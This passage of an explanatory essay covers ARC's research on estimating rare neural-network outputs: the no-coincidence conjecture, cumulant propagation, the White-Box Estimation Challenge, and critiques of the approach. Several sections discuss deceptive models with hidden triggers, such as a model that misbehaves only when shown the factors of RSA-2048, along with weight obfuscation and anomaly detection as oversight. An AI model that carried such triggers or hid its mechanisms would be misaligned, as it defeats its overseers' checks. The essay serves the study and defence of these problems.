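Christiano's case for short explanations starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the network. If that holds, and developers found networks by trying random weights, a random search for the explanation would be at least as quick as the search for the network. Real training makes many small changes instead, so the argument has to work at each step. If someone already has a good explanation and training changes the network slightly, a change of similar size should update the explanation. In the ARC post that sets this out, Christiano says that gradient descent, the method developers actually use, is harder to analyse, but he thinks the argument could plausibly extend to it.

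The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simple hope that an explanation never needs to be longer than the rules of the system it explains. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and the number of live cells among its eight neighbours. Christiano estimates that the rules take about 200 bits to write down. But some regularity on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to specify. Such a pattern could be any size, so an explanation can be much longer than the rules.

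He repairs the argument by comparing the computation needed to find the explanation with the computation needed to run the system. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid and can produce correlations between distant events, but they have a large effect only if the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. A glider fits in a three-by-three box, and any given arrangement of nine cells appears at a given place in a random grid with probability 1/512, so a random grid of a million cells should contain about 2,000 copies. A search that simulates as many random cells as the system does should therefore find gliders about as quickly as the system produces them.

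Christiano describes this weaker hope about the difficulty of finding an explanation as a conjecture. He says only that it looks plausible and that he knew of no clear counterexample.

I think the repair is weakest for rare outputs. A given pattern of 250 cells appears at a given place in a random grid with probability below 10⁻⁷⁵. If a bad output depended on that pattern, searching random grids for it would be no better than sampling. Someone would have to deduce from the rules that the pattern mattered. A trained network may be easier, because training may have stored the dangerous mechanism in the weights, where a search could look for it directly.

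### The no-coincidence principle

Christiano's argument assumes that an explanation exists. ARC bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would assume that something caused the excess, even if they couldn't prove it.

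Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, where every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The probability of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such cases for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

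The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise such reasons when given a circuit and a string of advice about its structure. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short string must make the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no string may make it accept. "Reasonably short" means that the string's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, although Neyman thinks a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough.

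The remaining 1 per cent makes this much weaker than asking for a proof. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. With the 1 per cent allowance, the program can accept a circuit because its structure makes the property fairly likely. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ cases are then relevant, and each fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of no failure is about 37 per cent. The program has to accept such a circuit when the property holds, and it may also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

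The conjecture is about random circuits, but ARC wants to explain neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. They show that a very wide network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

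The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average is positive. With ReLU, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. If we subtract a constant from ReLU so that its average is zero, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and approaches zero. Dunbar and Aaronson propose using networks of this second kind in place of the circuits. The coincidence would then be that no input in a chosen set produces an output whose values are all negative.

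They argue that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and should be expected inside AI models. Their result gives ARC a more relevant setting for the question but doesn't answer it. The networks are untrained, and for most activation functions their width must grow exponentially with depth. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture, but the original remains unproved.

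### Matolcsi's doubts

Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but accepts that it might be true. While he worked at ARC, the researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple heuristic reason for them. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

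The kind of counting that works for twin primes gives the wrong answer for the Hadamard conjecture, which implies that a 100 × 100 grid can be filled with 1s and −1s so that every two rows agree in exactly half their places. In a random grid, two given rows do this about 8 per cent of the time. There are 4,950 pairs of rows and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grids, so if the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable grids would be below 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. A correction for odd and even numbers still leaves it below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Yet mathematicians know how to construct a suitable grid of this size. Any heuristic explanation of the conjecture therefore has to include some structure that this counting misses.

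Matolcsi also doubts that anyone will soon create a formal language for all such arguments. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without one, and he thinks inventing it would be revolutionary. By the time he wrote, ARC had set that project aside to concentrate on neural networks.

Even if short explanations always exist, they may be very hard to find, and Neyman's conjecture requires only that the right advice exists. Dunbar and Aaronson note that in the worst case someone can use cryptography to disguise how a model works. That person might be able to explain the model in a few lines, while everyone else would have to break the encryption. Ordinary training doesn't disguise a network deliberately, but ARC still has no adequate explanation of its 432-parameter network. Wu's estimator shows that a heuristic explanation can be far more accurate than a short proof, but only for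 one small transformer that researchers already understood. It is still a conjecture that explanations of networks in general stay short enough and can be found with little enough computation.

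## Can reading the weights give better estimates than running the network?

ARC can test its ideas without knowing whether short explanations always exist, by comparing estimates computed from a network's weights with estimates from sampling that use the same amount of computation. In 2026 its researchers showed that reading the weights gives more accurate estimates for wide networks with random weights and only a few layers. This advantage disappears as the networks get deeper, and ARC hasn't yet extended the result to trained networks.

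### The matching sampling principle

In ARC's example of three independent conditions, knowing the structure reduces the number of runs needed from about 10¹⁸ to about three million. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that knowledge of structure can always replace sampling, although in general it implies only that the estimates would be as good as sampling's.

If we run a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. According to ARC, every network architecture should have an estimator that does at least as well, once it receives suitable advice about the structure of the particular network. For every ε, the estimator should use no more computation than about 1/ε² runs, and it should satisfy

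E[(estimate − true average)²] ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)].

The advice can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. ARC averages the error over random contexts, the second input described earlier, so that the advice can't simply contain the answer.

The estimator also has to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Its example is the fraction of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from even odds for every number and updates only the 1,000 it has checked, giving 50.000002 per cent. This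 is much more accurate, because the true fraction is very close to a half.

The mechanistic answer would be very inaccurate if most of the unchecked numbers had an even number of prime factors. By the no-coincidence principle, ARC would expect such a large departure from even odds to have a reason, and someone could supply that reason as advice. The strictness is useful against a deceptive model, because its good behaviour on the inputs testers examine is no evidence of how it behaves on the rest.

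A hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits illustrates how a mechanistic estimator could keep up with sampling. A simple argument suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. The advice then needs to specify only which bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 settings.

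With a budget of 512 runs, the estimator could check half the cases and assume even odds for the others. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The improvement is modest because the remaining cases have no structure to exploit. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

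For rare outputs, the accuracy of sampling is very easy to match. If an output has probability p, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. So an estimator could beat sampling on every output too rare to sample and still give no information about any of them. The principle helps with rare outputs only if ARC's further hope about trained networks is right.

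The principle is also only a claim that good advice exists. ARC has a second version in which a program tracks the network's training and builds up the advice as it goes. This would use about as much computation as the training itself, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

Both versions of the principle are strong claims. If the principle holds, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each network's strategy, without having them play.

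### One neuron by hand

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it. The task was to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, given inputs that were independent standard Gaussian variables.

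For a single neuron, this is easy. Suppose the total z is a standard Gaussian variable and the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to get within 1 per cent of this.

The next layer is harder because the outputs of the first layer aren't Gaussian. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of two such neurons with independent inputs, and suppose a neuron in the next layer receives h₁ − h₂. This difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were Gaussian, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the Gaussian estimate is 17 per cent too high. The main reason is that h₁ and h₂ are both zero a quarter of the time, so their difference is often exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian almost never is.

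Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution and can correct this kind of error. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. For h₁ − h₂, the third cumulant is zero because the skews of h₁ and h₂ cancel, but the fourth is about 0.56. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which is still 11 per cent too high.

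This example is difficult because it has only two neurons. If a neuron instead received 128 such outputs minus 128 others, suitably scaled, the total would be much closer to Gaussian. The same fourth-order correction would then be only about 0.04 per cent. The calculation is therefore easier for wide layers.

### From layer to layer

Cumulant propagation does this for every neuron, one layer at a time. The user first chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. For the inputs, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is zero. The method then processes each layer in two steps.

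The first step is to multiply by the weights, and it introduces no new error. If Y = aX₁ + bX₂, then

- mean of Y = a · mean(X₁) + b · mean(X₂)
- variance of Y = a² · Var(X₁) + 2ab · Cov(X₁, X₂) + b² · Var(X₂).

Higher orders follow the same pattern, with three weights in each term for third-order cumulants and four for fourth-order ones.

The second step is to apply the activation function. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it awkward to combine with cumulants, so the method replaces it with a sum of polynomials called a Hermite expansion. For a standard Gaussian input,

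ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − …

The constant term is the average found above. Cutting the series off at a given degree gives the polynomial of that degree that best approximates the activation function, on average over the Gaussian. The average of a polynomial depends only on cumulants, so the method can compute the cumulants after the activation function from those before it. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

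The series causes trouble when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. If two neurons receive standard Gaussian totals with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

In a layer of 256 random neurons, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/16. Keeping only the first term changes their covariance by about 2 per cent, and the error shrinks as the layer gets wider. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1. The first term alone gives 0.25, whereas the true variance is 0.341, and widening the layer doesn't reduce this error.

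Wu and colleagues avoid this by also expanding powers of the activation function. The square of the ReLU output averages exactly 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up, which for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

A layer of width 256 has 256 means, 65,536 covariances (counting each pair in both orders), about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. For orders above two, the researchers found a factorised form that stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly and reduces the computation by roughly a factor of the width.

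Others had used simpler versions of the method. Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a single neuron's output in 1999, and later researchers added covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to cumulants of any order and worked out how large its errors are.

### How much better than sampling

Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations per layer to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that basic cumulant propagation also needs at most about n²/ε², and that the factorised version needs about n/ε². At width 256, the factorised version would take 1/256 as many operations as sampling, ignoring constant factors.

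The proof assumes that the weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance 2/n, and that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. The factor of n also requires high accuracy, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to be that accurate. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would remove this condition. The proof bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, so the error for an individual network could be much larger.

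The researchers used ReLU networks and measured each network's true averages with about 17 billion runs. They then compared methods using the same number of arithmetic operations for each. At width 256, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

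With 8 hidden layers, the factorised versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, measured relative to the variance of a single output, is at most

c · (L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. Going from 4 layers to 8 would then multiply the limit by 16 when K = 4. Making the network twice as wide would cancel this, although the calculation would take much longer. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

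These comparisons have so far measured the advantage in arithmetic operations, not running time. In Wu and colleagues' code, a small share of the operations took most of the running time, and the counts leave out redundant work that better code would avoid. They expect to be able to fix the timing problem.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues created a rare event by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The neuron's average output is then the probability that its total exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, set K to 3, and compared the results with sampling that used a similar amount of computation (N = 5,695 runs).

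With N = 5,695 runs, the smallest probability that sampling can usefully detect is about 1/N, or 1.8 in 10,000. At probabilities 100 times lower, about 1.8 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000 per cent there, mostly because one occurrence of the rare output makes the estimate 100 times too high. Reducing that error to 30 per cent would take more than six million runs. Cumulant propagation continued to beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N.

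This is much better evidence for ARC's approach than the language-model experiments, where the method that assumed independence was often wrong by a large factor. But the event here is much easier to estimate. A wide random network has no hidden mechanism that produces the event by a separate route. A neuron's total is nearly Gaussian, so the chance that it exceeds 3 depends mainly on its mean and variance, and higher cumulants supply the corrections.

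### Training on an estimate

If a dangerous event never appears in a network's training examples, ordinary training doesn't penalize the network for it. Cumulant propagation gives an estimate of the event's probability that changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could adjust the weights to lower that estimate without observing the event.

Wu and colleagues tried a simple version of this, which they call mechanistic distillation. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. Training reduced an estimate of the average difference between the two networks, without running either on examples. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step.

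The researchers suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation is weakest on narrow networks. The experiment included no rare event, so it doesn't test the main reason for training this way. Fischer and colleagues had earlier used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The approach can therefore work on learned weights in simple cases, although the new guarantees don't apply there.

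### Random products

ARC has had similar success with a group of problems outside neural networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems whose answer is the average value of a product of many random factors. One such problem is estimating the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every vector on a given list.

If the vectors are all at right angles, the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, so the probability that all 30 hold is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are only nearly at right angles, and the difference can matter. For two vectors at 60 degrees to each other, the probability that both conditions hold is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

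ARC's algorithm takes the vectors one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates whether a direction has met every condition so far, multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree. After the last vector, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC says this competes with sampling, and that the same approach can estimate how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula. It also works for the permanent of a random grid of 1s and −1s, which resembles the determinant but is much harder to compute.

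ARC solved these problems for random vectors, formulas and grids. It has no general solution for vectors distributed unevenly across directions in an arbitrary way, or for vectors produced by a learning algorithm.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. ARC wrote that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

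The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, kept the width and raised the depth to 32 layers. The limit allowed roughly 65,000 runs of each network. After the phase closed, the organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that the contestant jamesrahenry compiled with help from a language model, suggests what went wrong with the mechanistic methods. A calculation that tracked only Gaussian distributions had about 40 times the mean squared error of plain sampling. Small errors in the means passed from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulated over the 32 layers. The benefit from adding third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32,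 and the fourth-order calculation ran out of memory.

Some of the better published entries combined reading the weights with running the network. One team used a Gaussian calculation that took little compute to find neurons that were almost always off or almost always on. A neuron outputs zero when it is off, and ReLU leaves its input unchanged when it is on, so the program could simplify both kinds and use its samples on the uncertain neurons. Another team used the weights to calculate the average activations at layer 6 and compared them with the averages in its sample. The difference showed how unrepresentative the sample was, and correcting for it reduced the error by a factor of 2.4.

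The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and the leading contestants published nothing, so the organisers' remark about sampling is better evidence of which methods won. The remark doesn't refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm, since contestants may not find that algorithm in several weeks. But they had a strong incentive to beat sampling with any method that worked, and at 32 layers most of those who succeeded used a cleverer form of sampling.

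Phase 2 offers another $100,000 in prizes. The organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjectured limit is right, the change from L/n = 1/8 to 1/64 makes the third-order limit about 500 times smaller, while the accuracy of sampling stays about the same for a given number of runs. If mechanistic methods win Phase 2, that would confirm that they do well in wide, shallow networks, but it wouldn't reverse the result at 32 layers. Submissions close on 17 October 2026. In early October, the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks and had not announced final results for either phase.

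Large language models are deep, but they are also very wide. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a main width of 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width is about 1/128. Depth alone may not rule out this kind of calculation for these models. Training is a larger obstacle because it has changed their weights.

### Every weight, but no circuits

Cumulant propagation uses every weight in the network but doesn't identify any features or circuits. It computes up to millions of numbers per layer, which describe how the neurons vary together but not what any neuron is for. *Low Probability Estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, with accuracy as the test of understanding. By that definition, ARC understands wide, shallow random networks quite well.

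This supports the claim that an explanation needn't be readable, but it is weaker support for the claim that an explanation can leave things out. The method ignores all cumulants above order K, and Wu and colleagues could prove this is safe only because the weights are random. Independent random weights are very unlikely to make many neurons depend on one another in a way that cumulants up to order K don't capture.

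Training can easily produce such a dependence. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network computes X₃ = X₁X₂. Each pair of variables is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate that they all equal 1 with probability 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because X₃ must be 1 whenever the other two are. Third-order cumulants would detect this dependence, but if there were ten variables and one was the product of the other nine, cumulants below the tenth order would miss it. A layer of width 256 has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants.

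ARC accepts that this will make cumulant propagation fail on some trained networks. It has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. The largest cumulants in these networks may be of high order, so ARC instead describes the network's whole function as a polynomial and supplies the coefficients as advice. In 2025 it had found a way to fit the coefficients into the advice but was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the average from them.

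Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights of trained networks in general as a structured part that training has selected plus a random part, but they leave the details to future work. Someone would first have to find the structured part. ARC's researcher, discussing how to identify structure and turn it into advice, writes that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

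## Does a good estimate of a tail probability require modelling every mechanism?

Critics of rare-output estimation argue that estimating the probability of a rare output well requires finding every mechanism that could produce it. If they are right, the method needs as complete an account of the network as full reverse engineering does. Their argument is sound for guarantees. It is weaker for best guesses, except when training has shaped the part of the network that nobody has explained. ARC's own position has moved closer to the critics' since 2025.

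### One missing route

A bad output can arise in several ways. If the ways don't overlap, its probability is their sum:

P(bad) = P(way 1) + P(way 2) + … + P(way k).

An estimate that leaves out one term is too low by exactly that term, however accurate the others are.

Suppose a company uses a language model to pay invoices, and the bad output is a payment to the wrong account. An analyst finds one way this can happen. The model misreads the account number on one invoice in 10,000, and a later check independently misses the mistake one time in 100,000. The analyst therefore estimates a probability of 10⁻⁹.

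The analyst has missed a second mechanism. When an invoice has a certain unusual layout, the model copies the account number from the wrong page and skips the check. One invoice in 5 million has this layout, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of paying the wrong account. The true probability is about 200 times the estimate, although the analyst's explanation is correct for 99.99998 per cent of invoices. A million test payments would probably not reveal the problem, since there is about an 82 per cent chance that they would all go to the right account.

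### What a guarantee needs

Let U be the set of inputs for which an explanation leaves the network's behaviour open. Without further information, the network might fail on all of them, so the best available guarantee is

P(bad) ≤ P(bad and not in U) + P(U).

An explanation can guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ only if P(U), the probability of an input it doesn't cover, is also below 10⁻⁹. If it covers 99.99 per cent of inputs, P(U) is 10⁻⁴. Even if it proves that the network never fails on the inputs it covers, the failure rate could still be as high as 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the limit.

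Many explanations are slightly wrong on every input instead of leaving out a particular set of inputs. Suppose a simplified version of a network reproduces its logits with an average squared error of 10⁻⁴, and a bad output requires an error of at least 1. At most one input in 10,000 can have an error that large, because a larger share would push the average above 10⁻⁴. This guarantee is again 100,000 times too weak.

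A developer could get the guarantee without explaining U by refusing every input that belongs to it. At a billion requests a day, that would mean 100,000 refusals a day. The developer could instead test U separately. The failure rate within U has to be below 10⁻⁵, and establishing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, compared with three billion on ordinary inputs.

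Both options require a reliable way to recognise the inputs in U. ARC hopes to develop one, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an input when the network gives an acceptable output for an unusual reason. An ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Treating the rest as random

Matolcsi's example of ten random words that lead ChatGPT to a threat relies on the enormous number of routes to that threat. But an outcome can have many routes without having many mechanisms. About 7 × 10²⁰ of the possible sequences of 100 fair coin tosses contain at least 80 heads. We can calculate their total probability, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, without listing them, because the tosses are independent and follow the same rule.

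A best guess can treat the unexplained part of a network in a similar way. Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to U, and on those inputs the network's output looks like an arbitrary choice from 50,000 tokens, one of which is bad. The best guess for U's contribution is then 10⁻⁴/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the guaranteed limit is 10⁻⁴, which is 50,000 times higher.

The accuracy of this guess depends on how many inputs U contains. With 5 billion equally likely inputs, we would expect 100,000 failures, give or take about 300, so the guess would be accurate to within about 0.3 per cent. With only 5,000 inputs, we would expect 0.1 failures, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that none fails. If any does, the true contribution is at least 2 × 10⁻⁸, ten times the guess.

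If the outputs really are arbitrary, we couldn't work out which of these is the case from any explanation, but we could find out by running the network on all 5,000 inputs. ARC calls this kind of detail "unexplainable randomness" and expects an estimator to deal with it by computation. So a good estimate doesn't require explaining everything the network does, as long as the unexplained part has no structure that affects the answer.

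### Separating structure from randomness

Suppose, for example, that every second bit in a 1,000-bit string copies the one before it, and the other 500 are random. The copying rule is the string's structure, and someone who knows it can predict the string's general properties without knowing the random bits. ARC has drawn on a related idea from computer science called sophistication. Informally, a string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a random member.

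ARC would like to describe a trained network in the same way, as a typical draw from some unusual distribution. It outlines one possible method, which starts with an estimator that needs no advice and works on any network that cannot be efficiently compressed. For a structured network, the advice would be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights, and the estimator would analyse that program instead. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow a shorter description.

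Training can introduce structure that is hard to see in the individual weights. Consider a neuron that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs, all +1 or −1, by a random weight with a typical size of 0.032 and adds up the results. The total has a standard deviation of about 1, so it exceeds 6 with probability 10⁻⁹. Suppose that one time in 10 million the 1,000 inputs form a fixed pattern, and the rest of the time they are random. As long as the weights are random too, the pattern is no more likely than any other set of inputs to push the total above 6, and 10⁻⁹ remains a good estimate.

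Suppose training adds 0.01 to each weight where the pattern has +1 and subtracts 0.01 where it has −1. Each change is only about a third of the size of a typical weight. On random inputs the changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation rises by only about 5 per cent. On the pattern their contributions are all positive and add 10 to the total, which then almost always exceeds 6. The true probability is just over 10⁻⁷, about a hundred times the original guess.

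Anyone who knows the pattern can detect the change easily, and writing the pattern down takes only one bit per weight. Someone who doesn't know it could look at how the weights changed during training. Gradient descent changes this neuron's weights in proportion to its inputs, so if the pattern appeared in training, a record of the updates would contain it. But a dangerous mechanism could develop without its trigger appearing in training, and the record would then be harder to interpret.

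Wu and colleagues proved that their method works on random networks. They list networks with learned weights and networks with deliberately chosen weights as open problems, and think both will probably require access to the process that produced the weights.

It is also unclear what the random part of a trained network looks like. The interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, commenting on ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), asked which independence assumption would capture the irregular texture of a cat's fur inside an image network. The hairs are related but not identical, and he said that ARC had no guess about which assumption would work. He thought independence assumptions were useful but saw little evidence that they should be the foundation for explaining networks. Hilton replied that he couldn't fully rebut this, and that ARC's research had been moving towards a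 less specific idea of an explanation.

Vaintrob also suggested a safer way to leave out details of a network. An assumption that some number in the network is exactly zero fails as soon as training changes that number slightly. Physicists often rely on assumptions that remain true under small changes, which lets them ignore most of the fine detail in a system. If trained networks have similarly stable properties, an estimator could ignore some details even if training had influenced them. He offered this as a direction for research and didn't identify such a property for large language models.

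### When somebody chose the rest

An adversary can make the random guess much less accurate. In the example with 5,000 unexplained inputs, an adversary who controlled the network's output on each one could make all 5,000 outputs bad. The true probability would then be 10⁻⁴, which is 50,000 times the best guess. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so specifying all 5,000 outputs takes about 78,000 bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights stores 16 billion bits, far more than these choices require.

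Checking each component separately wouldn't be enough to rule this out. One of ARC's researchers points out that no single neuron can be deceptively aligned, because deception depends on how the components interact. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and a dangerous mechanism could involve many more than three neurons. The researcher wants to divide the network into simple, independent pieces that "can't conspire".

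Dunbar and Aaronson noted that someone could also use cryptography to disguise a network deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique disguises programs so that, if two of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which disguised version came from which program. ARC accepts that analysing weights disguised in this way would be hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

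Even a complete account of the network might not be enough. Matolcsi discusses an example of Christiano's in *Low Probability Estimation*, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication. Testers could fill documents with random numbers of the right length, but the chance of including a correct factor would be around 10⁻³⁰⁸. If the model also failed by accident with probability 10⁻¹⁵, the trigger would change the total failure probability by about one part in 10²⁹³.

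Matolcsi concludes that training the model to lower this estimate would probably not remove the behaviour, because the signal would be too weak to distinguish from the noise. ARC responds that testers need a way to define distributions they can't sample from, such as documents that contain the correct factors. The model would be certain to misbehave on that distribution, and an estimator could in principle detect this from the check in the weights, without being given the factors. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this.

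### Deciding what deserves an explanation

In 2024 and early 2025, ARC planned to explain only part of a network's behaviour. It would give an explanation-finding program a budget equal to some percentage of the computation used for training. A loss function, a formula that scores explanations, would determine which parts of the behaviour were most important to explain. The program would start with the parts that were important and easy to explain, and ARC hoped it would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. ARC researchers used the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of spending this budget well.

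Matolcsi considered capacity allocation a crucial, unsolved problem. The problem is especially clear for rare outputs. Suppose the loss function rewards an explanation for each bit by which it makes the network's outputs less surprising, averaged over all inputs. A mechanism that acts on one input in 10 million and saves 30 bits each time improves the average by 0.000003 bits. An ordinary mechanism that saves a tenth of a bit on 1 per cent of inputs improves it by 0.001 bits, more than 300 times as much. A program with limited capacity would explain the ordinary mechanism first and might never reach the rare one.

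One defence of ARC's plan was that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent divides a network's limited number of weights between memorised facts and general rules without anyone specifying how, and the same process might allocate an explanation's capacity just as well. Matolcsi answered that an explanation must also cover deceptive plans, even if they have no effect on the network's performance in training, while using no capacity on the many other details that have no effect either.

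ARC also considered working backwards from the catastrophe. Suppose developers have a trusted program that can recognise a catastrophic action but is too slow to check every action after release. They could attach it to the network and ask why the combined system so rarely reports a catastrophe. Tracing the answer back through the program might show which parts of the network matter. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had no plan for this tracing step, and that he didn't think the trusted program idea had brought ARC much closer to solving capacity allocation.

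Another possible limit was to require knowing the probability of a catastrophe only "as well as the model does". Matolcsi spent a year trying to work out what this meant. If it meant the probability that a deceptive model assigns to its trigger, he thought ARC had returned to one of its older problems, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to extract information that a model represents internally but doesn't report. That probability would be in the model's planning on a single occasion, and he didn't see how calculations over a whole distribution of inputs would help extract it.

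### Explaining everything

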